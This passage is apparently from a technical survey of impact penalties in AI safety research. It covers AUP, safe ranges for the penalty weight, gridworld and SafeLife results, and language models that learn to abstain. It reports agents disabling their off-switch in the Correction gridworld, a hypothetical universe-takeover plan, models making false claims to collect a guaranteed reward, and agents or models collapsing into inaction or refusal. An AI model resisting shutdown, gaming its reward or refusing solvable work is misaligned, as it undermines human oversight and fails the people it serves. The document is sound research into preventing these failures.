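A designer who knows all four numbers can set R to S/(H − L), about 3.3 in the example, instead of searching for a value. The agent then does satisfactory work on the first try.

The designer may often know the ratio C/S better than S itself. They might be confident that any catastrophe would have ten times the impact of a useful plan without knowing what number the measure assigns to either. They can use the ratio to work out how large their steps can be, but not where the safe range is.

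If the designer starts below R₁ and raises R by the same factor at each step, and that factor is less than 1 + α, the search must land in the safe range. The first setting at or above R₁ is less than 1 + α times the previous setting, which was below R₁. It is therefore below (1 + α)R₁, and so below R₂.

In the example, the refined form allows any factor below 4.5. A designer who starts at 0.01 and triples R each time tries 0.03, 0.09, 0.27, 0.81, 2.43 and then 7.29, which lies between 3.3 and 15.

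The buffer also lets the designer stop as soon as the agent's plan earns a task reward of at least L. This happens no later than the first setting at or above R₁, and every setting up to that point is below R₂, so the plan can't be catastrophic. Without a known buffer, the designer can't use the task reward to decide when to stop.

If the designer can establish a gap, the theorem therefore answers the objection to fixed steps raised by Armstrong and Levinstein and by Lindner and colleagues. It doesn't show that such a gap is common.

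### Why R = 1 may already be too high

The search has to start below R₂, but the buffer alone doesn't determine the value of R₂. TurnTrout poses this problem as an exercise. A team about to launch a capable AI with a good impact measure and a proven 1-buffer plans to start at R = 1 and raise it modestly until the results are good. One member has a nagging feeling that this is unsafe, but the team lead refuses to delay the launch without a specific reason. The specific reason is that nobody has shown that R = 1 is below R₂.

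The buffer is a ratio, so it stays the same when the team changes the unit of impact, but the safe values of R change. Suppose the team in the spam example switches to a unit 100 times as large. The filter's impact becomes 0.01 and the shutdown's becomes 0.1. The safe range now runs from 0.02 to 0.18, which is still a factor of nine. An agent that starts at R = 1 is above this range, so it shuts down the internet immediately.

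TurnTrout's solution is to start R at the impact of something harmless, such as making one paperclip, and raise it by that amount each time. This starting value is safe for the same reason that R₂ is at least C. With rewards between 0 and 1, any plan with impact greater than R scores below zero, so the agent would rather do nothing. If R equals the impact of making one paperclip, the agent won't choose a plan with more impact than that.

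If useful work has a million times the impact of a paperclip, raising R by one paperclip's worth at a time may take about a million steps. Multiplying R by 1.9 each time, which the team's 1-buffer permits, takes 22. Starting far too low therefore adds few steps when the increases are proportional, so a designer who is unsure about the unit can choose a very cautious starting value.

### Hobson's objection

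In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson gave the example of an AI that finds a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. By the overtaking rule, this plan beats doing nothing once R is above 10⁻⁹⁵⁰, so no practical setting would prevent it. Hobson suspected such a plan would involve taking over the universe, and thought a hard constraint on impact would be better than a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh.

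TurnTrout replied that the reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the agent is safe if it meets the theorem's conditions. If the reward can't exceed 1, a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ can't score best until R reaches 10⁵⁰. TurnTrout also saw good theoretical reasons to avoid hard constraints, but conceded that they make the buffer criterion simpler. With a hard constraint, an α-buffer only requires the first catastrophe to have 1 + α times the impact of the first reasonable plan, whatever their rewards, so an impact ratio of 10 gives a 9-buffer.

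The reply is right if the designer caps the reward, but rescaling the reward wouldn't help. Any finite set of plans has a highest and a lowest reward, so the designer could always shift and scale the rewards to fit between 0 and 1. In Hobson's case, that would give the takeover a reward of 1 and every ordinary plan a reward near 0. H − L would be so small that no realistic gap in impact could make up for it. The theorem therefore requires that the reward have a maximum and that satisfactory plans earn a substantial share of it.

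The required impact ratio depends heavily on that share. For a 1-buffer, the simple form requires a ratio of about 7 if satisfactory plans differ by 0.3 in reward, and 200 if they earn between 0.01 and 0.02.

Armstrong and Levinstein's condition that an agent should be able to get close to the maximum reward fairly easily serves the same purpose. Suppose a designer wants 1,000 paperclips and sets the reward to reach its maximum of 1 at that number. If an ordinary factory is certain to fill the order, H is 1 and a catastrophic plan can't earn more. The factory has less impact, so it scores higher at every R. If the factory has only a 99% chance of success, a catastrophic plan that removes all risk of failure could raise the expected reward by 0.01. With S = 1 and C = 10, that plan can't outscore the factory unless R is above 900.

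### How well the designer has to know the gap

To apply the theorem, the designer needs only a lower bound on the impact of catastrophes relative to that of reasonable plans. They don't have to list the catastrophes or know how much the task reward overvalues them. TurnTrout admits that the reasoning behind this bound will be informal, but argues that it at least concerns the right quantity, whereas a designer without the theorem might just think that the penalty is "probably severe enough".

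The bound has to cover every catastrophe, so one overlooked case can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the designer in the example believes that C is 10, but one catastrophic plan has a reward of 1 and an impact of only 2. The best satisfactory plan still has a reward of 0.7 and an impact of 1. Relying on the ratio of 4.5, the designer starts at R = 1 and quadruples it. At R = 1 the agent does nothing. At R = 4 the satisfactory plan scores 0.45 and the catastrophic plan scores 0.5. The search skipped the range between about 1.4 and 3.3, where the satisfactory plan beats both the catastrophic plan and doing nothing.

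The gap can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the designer's estimates. If publicity or chaotic weather adds 100 units of impact to every plan except doing nothing, the ratio in the example falls from 10 to 110/101, or about 1.09, and the theorem no longer guarantees any buffer. A more ambitious task also shrinks the ratio, because even acceptable ways of doing it have a larger impact. If the measure ranks harms wrongly, as in Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, it may assign less impact to the catastrophe than to the satisfactory plan.

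TurnTrout sets these problems aside by assuming a measure that puts catastrophes far away and reasonable plans nearby. The theorem shows how to choose R given such a measure, so most of the difficulty lies in building the measure.

### A plan at the top of the range

The formula for R₁ contains H, so there has to be a plan that earns H. It isn't enough to assume that some plan falls in the satisfactory range, though a reader could take that to be what TurnTrout's statement of the theorem means by "at least one plan like this".

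Suppose the designer accepts rewards from 0.4 to 0.7, but the only satisfactory plan earns 0.4, with an impact of 1. A slightly inadequate plan earns 0.39, with an impact of 0.5, and a catastrophic plan earns 1, with an impact of 10. The refined formula still gives R₁ ≈ 3.3 and R₂ = 15, which implies that a safe range exists.

The agent never chooses the satisfactory plan. The inadequate plan beats doing nothing once R reaches about 1.3. The satisfactory plan has half a unit more impact than the inadequate plan and earns only 0.01 more reward, so it can't overtake the inadequate plan until R = 50. The catastrophic plan overtakes the inadequate plan at about R = 15.6. A designer who starts at R = 1.25 and repeatedly quadruples it gets an inactive agent, then the inadequate plan at R = 5, and then the catastrophic plan at R = 20.

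To avoid this, the designer should set H to a reward they are confident the agent can earn by acceptable means with an impact of at most S. Underestimating this reward is the safe error because it makes H − L smaller, which raises R₁ and lowers the buffer the designer can claim.

### Learning the measure first

The proof assumes that the agent already knows the values of reward and impact, but an AUP agent has to learn them. Before it can calculate its penalty, it has to explore to estimate how well it could pursue each of the other goals that the measure tracks.

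Schimpf and Fluri consider the guarantees about AUP's degree of impact a very promising direction, but they argue that the method isn't safe when the agent first acts in the real world. If the agent explores there, nothing ensures that it avoids side effects while its estimates are still poor. If it explores in a training environment, its estimates may be wrong once it leaves. Even if a designer starts with a suitably low R and raises it in suitably small steps, the agent could cause a catastrophe because it underestimates the impact of its plan.

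The self-adjusting weight in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* comes with a different kind of guarantee, one on the rate of violations.

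## Choosing the unit of impact in gridworlds

A designer who knows the buffer can work out how large each step can be, but the safe values of R still depend on the unit of impact. In 2018, Turner proposed counting impact in paperclips for AUP. A year later, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli measured it as a share of what the agent could otherwise achieve, and a single penalty weight then worked in five small test environments.

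### Counting in paperclips

Turner (2018), in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, considers it "nigh impossible" for people to work out a sensible scale for the penalty themselves. The designer instead builds a device that spends a tiny amount of energy making one paperclip whenever the agent sends it a signal. The impact unit is the penalty for sending that signal, which the agent recalculates at every time step. A plan then scores

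$$\text{score} = u - \sum_k \frac{\text{penalty of action } k}{N \times \text{impact unit}},$$

where u is the task reward, between 0 and 1. N is the allowance counted in paperclips, and N times the impact unit is the allowance R from the previous section.

As before, the agent prefers doing nothing to any plan that exceeds the allowance, here N units. The agent also has to count the impact of its past actions until the end of a long period, such as 100 years. Otherwise it could use up the whole allowance again each time it made a new plan.

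The size of the impact unit can decide whether the agent accepts being switched off. In one of the post's examples, an agent expects a person to switch it off, and disabling the switch has a penalty of 0.95. With N = 1 and an impact unit of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 1.9, which is more than any plan can gain, so the agent leaves the switch alone. Setting N = 100 with a unit of 0.005 would have the same effect. But if the designer chose N = 100 and the paperclip device turned out to have an impact of 0.05, the scaled penalty would fall to 0.19, and the agent would disable the switch if it gained more than 0.19 by staying on.

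A unit that is too small makes the agent idle, but one that is too large is dangerous, so Turner wants the unit to be at most the impact of one paperclip. The agent can calculate the impact of 50 similar actions, take the smallest value above zero, and then keep the smallest value it has ever found. An agent could also gain from making the unit larger, so any action it expects to enlarge the unit receives a penalty of 1.01, which no task reward can outweigh. If the unit is zero, every action except doing nothing receives that penalty.

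*Towards a New Impact Measure* leaves open how much noise would interfere with this scheme. Almost any action slightly changes the chance that people will shut the agent down, and so changes its long-term ability to pursue other goals. The penalty includes these small changes, but the impact unit covers only the immediate impact of making the paperclip. If the noise alone exceeds N units, the agent does nothing.

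### A share of what the agent could achieve

The 2019 method doesn't need a paperclip device. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, Turner and colleagues define the penalty as

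$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

Gains in ability add to the penalty as much as losses do. A vacuuming robot is penalized for knocking over a table, which makes it harder to set the table, and for accidentally turning on the stove, which makes it easier to make an omelet.

The agent then maximizes an adjusted reward, where r is the task reward:

$$r_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing).$$

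The scale (SCALE in the paper) is the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing for one step. Suppose there are two goals, with values of 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing and 7 and 7 if it pushes a box. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16, so the push has a scaled impact of 4/16 = 0.25. With λ = 0.67, the push reduces the agent's reward by about 0.17. If the designer multiplied both auxiliary rewards by a thousand, the penalty and the scale would grow by the same factor, so the reduction would stay the same.

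An early version of the paper kept the 2018 notation, with an impact unit of one hundredth of the scale and an allowance of N = 150 units. The penalty weight is then λ = 100/N ≈ 0.67, the default in the later version.

The designer can also use the penalty for a mild reference action as the unit. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a vacuum cleaner that earns 0.5ᵏ the k-th time it sucks up dirt. With no penalty, it keeps dumping the same dirt and sucking it up again. If the unit is the impact of pausing for an extra step, each suck incurs a penalty of 1/(Nγ), where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. The agent stops when the next suck would earn less than the penalty. With γ = 0.996, that means at most three sucks for N = 10 and at most six for N = 100.

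### The highest weight at which the agent finishes

In most of the gridworlds, the agent earns a task reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which also ends the episode. After that it can't collect any auxiliary reward, so Qᵢ is zero for every auxiliary goal. The penalty for the final step is therefore

$$\sum_i \left|0 - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right| = \text{Scale}(s).$$

The scaled impact is exactly 1, and the adjusted reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is greater than 1. The steps leading to the goal can only add penalties, while doing nothing has no penalty, so the agent never ends the episode at the goal.

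This result doesn't depend on the gridworld's layout or the designer's choice of auxiliary goals. It gives the designer a starting point for lowering λ, which a buffer alone doesn't provide, but it doesn't show how far the designer can lower λ before the agent causes side effects.

The threshold is also a poor indicator of harm. Finishing has an impact of 1 because the episode ends, no matter how carefully the agent reached the goal. A task that continued after the agent succeeded wouldn't have this threshold.

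### Rescaling the task reward

Suppose the designer multiplies the task reward by c and uses a new weight λ′. The adjusted reward becomes

$$c\,r - \lambda'\,\frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}} = c\left(r - \frac{\lambda'}{c}\,\frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}\right).$$

Multiplying an entire reward function by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. The agent therefore behaves as before if λ′/c = λ, so the designer must also multiply λ by c.

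If the goal is worth 10 instead of 1, the weight λ must be 6.7 to produce the behavior that 0.67 produced before, and the agent stops finishing the task when λ is above 10. A designer who kept the weight at 0.67 would get the behavior that 0.067 produced before. Lindner and colleagues observe that λ still has to convert units even when the impact measure is based on utility. The scale removes the units of the auxiliary rewards but not those of the task reward. A weight of 0.67 can carry over between the gridworlds partly because success earns 1 in all of them.

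The meaning of λ also depends on the discount factor γ. When γ is lower, the auxiliary values depend mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so the agent incurs a heavy penalty just for moving. Turner and colleagues got the best results with γ at about 0.996. Performance fell when γ was closer to 1 because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards can also change how much impact a given λ permits. If every auxiliary reward rises by 1, Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s, ∅) rise equally for any action that doesn't end the episode. The penalty stays the same but the scale grows, so the same λ permits more impact. Turner and colleagues prove that such a shift makes no difference when the scale is the penalty of a reference action, but this guarantee doesn't cover the scale they used in the gridworlds.

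### Five gridworlds

In each gridworld, the agent can move in four directions or do nothing. Turner and colleagues gave it 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state. These goals contained no information about which side effects to avoid. The weight λ stayed fixed throughout each run.

The gridworld experiments included two AUP agents and a third agent that maximized the task reward with no penalty. The model-free AUP agent learned from experience and compared acting with waiting for a single step. It trained for 6,000 episodes, acting mostly at random for the first 4,000. The planning AUP agent used the auxiliary values the model-free agent had learned and could look nine steps ahead in a simulator.

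| Gridworld | Behavior to avoid | No penalty | Model-free AUP | Planning AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a box irreversibly into a corner | fails | passes | passes |
| Damage | Bumping into someone who paces back and forth | fails | passes | passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | fails | fails | passes |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | passes | passes | passes |
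| Interference | Stopping an item on a belt from reaching a person | passes | passes | passes |

The agent without a penalty passes the last two tests because they check for problems that a badly designed penalty creates. For example, an agent penalized for differences from a world where it never acted has a reason to put the vase back on the belt, because in that world the vase would have stayed on the belt until it fell.

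The planning agent passed all five environments at the default λ of 0.67. This is good evidence that the scale makes the weight comparable across these environments, but the weight doesn't carry over to other impact measures. For relative reachability, Turner and colleagues had to use the equivalent of λ = 0.2 to get reasonable performance, and the agent still failed Correction and Offset.

### Lowering λ in Options and Correction

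Turner and colleagues then varied λ for the model-free agent. With λ above 1, the agent never finished a level. In Options, at moderate weights, it reached the goal without cornering the box, but side effects returned at low weights as the scaled penalty shrank. The agent seemed to become steadily less cautious as λ fell, as a designer searching for a weight would hope.

The results were different in Correction, where the agent shuts down unless it disables the off-switch within its first two steps. It can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is to leave the switch alone and not finish. The model-free agent did this only when λ was above 1.

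The AUP penalty doesn't discourage this agent from disabling the switch. The agent compares disabling it now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch and pursue any auxiliary goal. Both options leave it with nearly the same abilities, so the penalty is close to zero. Above λ = 1, the agent leaves the switch alone only because it no longer gains anything by reaching the goal.

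In Correction, the model-free agent goes from doing nothing to disabling its off-switch as the designer lowers λ past 1. No setting in between is both useful and safe, so lowering λ in smaller steps wouldn't help.

The planning agent avoids this failure because it compares what happens if it disables the switch and then waits with what happens if it only waits. If it only waits, it is shut down and can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so disabling the switch has a scaled impact of about 1. Reaching the goal adds another 1, which makes the plan worth roughly 1 − 2λ. At the default λ of 0.67, this is −0.34, and the agent lets itself be shut down. By this rough calculation, it would start disabling the switch if λ fell below about 0.5. The better comparison therefore makes 0.67 a safe setting, but if someone lowered λ until the agent finished the level, the agent would still disable the switch.

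### How far the gridworld evidence goes

Turner and colleagues conclude from Options that a designer can "seemingly" lower λ until the agent is effective, which reduces the risk of deploying one that isn't cautious enough. *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, 2018), the post that announced the paper, makes the stronger claim that the experimental result supports gradually raising the allowance as a safe way to find a "just right" level of impact.

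"Seemingly" is the better description. Options shows that the method can work, but the side effect there brings the agent very little. Cornering the box only saves time. Suppose the safe route takes two extra steps. With γ = 0.996, the delay reduces the value of reaching the goal by about 0.8%. If the short route has 0.1 more scaled impact, the agent prefers the safe route when

$$0.1\lambda > 0.008\,(1-\lambda), \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda > 0.07 \text{ or so}.$$

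The safe range would then run from about 0.07 to almost 1, and a designer could hardly miss it.

A side effect that increased the task reward would be much harder to prevent. If cornering the box raised the reward from 1 to 2, the short route would score about 2 − 1.1λ and the safe route about 1 − λ. The agent would corner the box as soon as λ fell below about 1.8, when the safe route would still score less than doing nothing. The catastrophic plans that worry Armstrong and Levinstein are of this kind, because they earn more task reward by exploiting a mistake in it.

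The experimenters also knew which side effects to look for. They scored each run by adding 1 for completing the task and subtracting 2 for the side effect, but the agent never saw the subtraction. In Options, both routes earn the same task reward, so a designer who hadn't thought of the box couldn't tell from the reward that λ was too low. These worlds are also tiny (Correction has only about 19 states), so the experimenters could check everything the agent might do.

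In a larger world, the designer can't do that. *Towards a New Impact Measure* acknowledges that nobody knows which new plans an allowance of N + 1 permits until they try it, and recommends that designers stop raising N as soon as the system is useful. Abram Demski, who gave feedback on the post, objected that people would be tempted to keep going to get more out of the agent. Turner agreed, but knew of no automatic way to find the lowest allowance that is both safe and workable without building in human values. Raising N step by step at least lets the designer learn from each setting.

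Learning values for 30 random auxiliary goals is feasible when there are few states, but Turner and colleagues thought it impractical in complex environments and suggested using a modest number of goals related to the task. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) instead used a single randomly generated goal in large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life.

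## Agents that learn to do nothing in SafeLife

In the examples so far, an agent did nothing mainly because doing nothing scored best. But as Li and Shi warned, an agent can also learn to do nothing because it stops exploring before it finds a better policy. The two kinds of inaction look alike but need different remedies. If doing nothing is optimal, the designer has to lower the penalty weight λ. If the agent has failed to learn, the same λ may work well once the agent gets better at its task.

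### How an agent stops exploring

Suppose a skilled agent always completes its task, with a reward of 1 and an impact of 2. It scores 1 − 2λ, so doing nothing is better only when λ is above 0.5. A beginner that acts almost at random completes the task in 5% of its attempts and has an average impact of 5, because it keeps knocking things over. Its average score is 0.05 − 5λ, which is negative when λ is above 0.01.

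At λ = 0.1, the skilled agent would gain 0.8 per attempt, but the beginner loses 0.45. Training reinforces whatever has scored better so far, so the beginner attempts the task less often and so succeeds less often. Over 2,000 episodes, a beginner that always attempts the task succeeds about 100 times, while one that attempts it in 1% of episodes succeeds about once, which leaves it almost nothing to learn from. Doing nothing is then a local optimum, because small changes to the policy lower the score, although a large change would raise it.

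| Skill | Success rate | Average impact | λ below which acting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 5% | 5 | 0.01 |
| Intermediate | 50% | 4 | 0.125 |
| Skilled | 100% | 2 | 0.5 |

A designer who wants a final λ of 0.1 can start below 0.01 and raise λ as the agent improves. If the agent is at the intermediate level when λ reaches 0.1, it scores 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 per attempt, so it keeps practicing.

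To find out why an agent trained with a high impact penalty does nothing, the designer can take a policy trained with a low penalty and calculate its score under the high one. If that score is above zero, doing nothing isn't optimal. A negative score is inconclusive, because that policy was trained with little incentive to avoid impact.

The standard practice problem *MountainCarContinuous v0* has a simple version of this trap. A car earns 100 points for reaching a target on a hill and loses points equal to the sum of its squared pushes. According to the problem's documentation, an agent that doesn't reach the target soon enough will learn that it is better not to move.

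Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained an agent to cross an island to a goal. Stepping into the water brought a penalty and ended the episode. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start. It had no action for standing still, so this was about as close as it could get to doing nothing. When the researchers also gave it the distance to the nearest water, it learned to reach the goal, so a better policy did exist. Without that information, it gave every square a low value, including the safe ones.

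Mani and colleagues also trained a simulated robotic hand to turn a pen, with a limit on how often the hand could drop it. Tightening the limit has much the same effect as raising a penalty. As the limit fell, the hand dropped the pen less often but became worse at the task, and at the tightest limit, 0.01, it didn't move. Earlier researchers had proposed resetting a stuck agent so that it explores again. When Mani and colleagues tried this, the agent failed far more often during training and performed little better.

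### SafeLife results by penalty weight

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built SafeLife, which they described in *SafeLife 1.0*, to test whether agents can learn to avoid side effects that nobody has listed for them. SafeLife follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. At every time step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbors comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies.

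The agent walks around the grid and can add or remove living cells next to it. In "append" levels, it earns 3 points for each cell it creates in a marked goal area. In "prune" levels, it earns 1 point for each red cell it removes. The levels also contain fragile green patterns that have no effect on the reward, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent has disturbed them. Some levels have spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

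The impact measure counts the cells that differ from the start of the level, excluding the agent and its goals. So at λ = 1, disturbing one green cell cancels the reward for removing one red cell. Wainwright and Eckersley gradually raised the penalty to its final value during training, then tested each agent ten times on each of 100 levels per task. In the table, the first number is task performance and the second is the side-effect score for green patterns, both as shares of the maximum possible.

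| Final λ | Append | Prune | Append with spawners | Prune with spawners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.76 / 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.70 / 0.21 | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.70 / 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.10 | not reported | not reported |

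Wainwright and Eckersley thought λ = 1 was a good compromise in the levels without spawners, although the agents still did a lot of damage. They concluded that no single penalty is "unambiguously optimal", because the penalty almost always reduced performance along with side effects. Results also varied widely between levels. In append levels at λ = 1, the standard deviation of the side-effect score was 0.21, as large as the average.

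Above λ = 1, the append agent became safer mostly by doing less. Its ratio of side effects to performance fell from 0.73 without a penalty to 0.50 at λ = 1, then hardly changed. At λ = 2, its average episode lasted 978 steps out of a maximum of about 1,000, compared with 499 without a penalty.

This passivity is probably a failure of learning. An agent can leave a level after completing only half of the task, a rule Wainwright and Eckersley chose so that agents could skip any part that required unsafe behavior. A careful agent could therefore earn some reward with little or no penalty, which would beat doing nothing even at a high λ. But the append agent was not very skilled even without a penalty, earning only 48% of the possible reward.

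The penalty did more harm in levels with spawners. The side-effect measure uses the starting state as its baseline, so it counts the cells that spawners create against the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that this makes the penalty look random to the agent and overwhelm the reward. At λ = 0.5, the prune agent responded by destroying the yellow patterns, which raised its side-effect score for them from 0.09 to 0.91. At λ = 1.5, that score was 0.11, about the same as when the patterns are left alone, so the agent had practically stopped acting.

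The weight that caused inaction also depended on the task. In navigation levels, where the agent only had to reach an exit, a λ of 0.1 cut the completion rate from 64% to 6.7%, but the agent caused about as many side effects as before.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) compared its method with an agent trained with a penalty weight of 0.3 on four SafeLife tasks. The penalized agent did about as well as SARL in levels that change only when the agent acts. In prune levels that change by themselves, it failed the task because it did very little, but it caused so few side effects that it would have looked successful on the side-effect score alone.

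Miret and colleagues train a second agent only to avoid side effects, and penalize the main agent when its choices differ from the second agent's. The main agent then learned the prune task, which the agent penalized directly for side effects had failed to learn. The new penalty still needs a weight, and they found that policies with few side effects often performed poorly because they did nothing significant. They recommend reporting the best available combinations of performance and side effects instead of results for one weight.

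### Raising the penalty during training

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli brought AUP to SafeLife in 2020. For the first 100,000 steps, the agent moves at random to collect images of the game, and a neural network learns to compress each image into a single number. That number serves as the reward for one auxiliary goal. The agent then spends a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal from different situations. In the final 3.9 million steps, it trains on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, while λ rises linearly from 0.001 to 0.1. (These weights aren't comparable with the 0.67 from the gridworlds, because this version doesn't divide the penalty by the scale.)

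The low starting value of the penalty weight λ lets the agent focus on the task first. Turner and colleagues explain that if λ is too large, the agent has no time to adapt its policy and chooses inaction to avoid the penalty. As λ rises slowly, the agent can look for ways to earn the same reward with fewer side effects.

They tuned the training settings on one task, an easy version of append, and then used the same settings on all four tasks. The table compares the AUP agent with an agent trained by the same method without a penalty.

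| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Easy append (used for tuning) | higher | 28% |
| Easy prune | about the same | about 75% |
| Append with more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Append with spawners | 111% | 39% |

A final λ of 0.1 therefore reduced side effects on three tasks that nobody had tuned it for. The tasks use the same game and have similar rewards, so this is only limited evidence that a weight can also work on other kinds of tasks. Agents trained with a simpler penalty on changed cells caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in the second and third tasks but earned less reward, and with spawners they usually earned none.

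Surprisingly, the AUP agent earned more reward than the unpenalized agent on two tasks. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn by acting as a hint. An agent with the best possible policy for the task reward couldn't gain in this way, but these agents' policies were still far from optimal.

These results have some weaknesses. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels used in training, usually in sets of eight, and side effects tended to increase with more levels. In a post about the paper, Turner reported a lot of variance between sets of levels and remained somewhat pessimistic about applying impact penalties directly to artificial general intelligence. Reviewers of the NeurIPS submission noted large overlaps between the agents' results. One was also surprised that a higher λ sometimes increased side effects and asked the researchers to check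 this.

Turner and colleagues also varied the final weight, λ, on the easy append task. At λ = 0.1, the agent earned 98% of the unpenalized agent's reward with just over half its side effects (the 28% in the table comes from a separate comparison). At λ = 0.5, it became more conservative. As they raised λ toward 1 and 5, the highest values they tried, the agent stopped moving entirely.

It isn't clear whether doing nothing was optimal at these higher weights. Every run raised λ to its final value over the same 3.9 million steps, so the weight rose about 50 times as fast in the run that ended at 5 as in the one that ended at 0.1. A slower increase might have kept the agent active at a higher weight.

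### Raising the weight in training and lowering it in deployment

This schedule raises λ during training, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein's search lowers it in deployment, which is meant to protect the world from an agent that is already competent. Raising λ gives the agent time to learn, but the agent causes side effects freely while λ is low. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an AUP agent can still make damaging mistakes during training, which would matter in a real factory but not in a game.

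A designer who lowers λ for an agent that is still learning may miss the safe range. In the example with the beginner, suppose a catastrophic plan scores best when λ is below 0.05. A skilled agent would do useful work at any λ between 0.05 and 0.5, but the beginner does nothing in that whole range. The designer keeps lowering λ until the beginner starts to act, just below 0.01. With λ this low, the agent learns to carry out the catastrophic plan as it becomes more skilled.

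The designer could avoid this by first training the agent in a simulator while raising λ, and checking that it can do the task. An agent that learned to do nothing in the simulator would be a poor choice for the search, because it might stay idle at a λ that would suit a skilled agent.

### Language models that stop answering

The SafeLife agents were small neural networks that started with no knowledge of their task. Language models start with far more skill, but they can also learn to do nothing, which for them may mean declining to answer.

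Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a scoring rule meant to discourage models from making things up. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and declining to answer scores 0. The best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 80% when λ is 4.

Suppose half the questions are easy for the model, which gets them right 95% of the time, and half are hard, which it gets right 20% of the time. At λ = 4, answering an easy question earns 0.75 on average, and answering a hard one loses 3. The best policy is to answer only the easy ones. But a model that starts out answering everything loses about 1.1 per question, and the quickest way to improve is to answer less often overall. The same parameters affect how likely it is to answer either kind of question, and the hard questions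 lower that likelihood four times as strongly as the easy ones raise it.

Che and colleagues observed this in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They tracked 500 questions that the model usually got right. Within ten training updates, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the ability. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000.

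The model has trouble recovering because its learning signal is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. A KL penalty, which pulls a model back toward its original behavior, weakens by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, so a designer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement. A larger model (7 billion parameters) also collapsed within ten updates and began answering again only after more than 6,000 updates.

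The training method can change the effective penalty weight. Methods that compare several attempts at the same question often divide the differences in reward by their spread. Once answers are so rare that a group of attempts contains at most one, this division cancels the size of the penalty, and the model learns as though λ were 1. A designer who chose λ = 9 would then be training with a much weaker penalty than intended. Che and colleagues confirmed this cancellation in a simplified test with weights of 1, 4 and 9.

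Their remedy is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence. The designer applies the threshold only at deployment, so the model never learns to stay silent. Under this threshold, the smaller model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. For an impact penalty, the equivalent might be to train an agent to predict the impact of its plans and apply λ only when it chooses between them. The planning agent in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds worked somewhat like this, since it used auxiliary values that another agent had already learned.

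In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a schedule that starts with easy conditions and then tightens them. Their models solved logic puzzles about whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. When it didn't follow, a model could falsely claim that it did and receive a guaranteed reward b, or try to show that the conclusion didn't follow and receive r if a checker accepted its work. Like inaction, the false claim tempts an unskilled model. If the model's attempts succeed with probability p, trying has the higher expected reward when pr is greater than b.

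One model started with p = 0.66, so pr was 0.92b under the original rewards. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained it with these rewards from the start, its share of honest answers fell to 4–15% and had recovered to at most 47% after 160 steps. They then trained the same model first without any reward for unproved claims, which raised p to 0.77. After they restored the original rewards, pr was about 1.07b, and at least 67% of the model's answers stayed honest in all three runs.

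A control experiment confirmed that the model's improvement at the puzzles matters. The researchers rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward as at the start, so the model gained nothing by getting better. Every such run with pr below b collapsed. Li and Shi's scripted demonstrations similarly give an agent some early successes to learn from.

### Letting the agent's behavior set the weight

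Some training methods adjust λ as the agent learns, so the designer doesn't have to fix the schedule in advance. These methods set a limit on violations, then raise λ when the agent exceeds the limit and lower it when the agent is well within the limit. The designer still has to choose how fast λ adjusts. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent breaks the limit if λ adjusts too slowly and becomes overly conservative if λ adjusts too aggressively.

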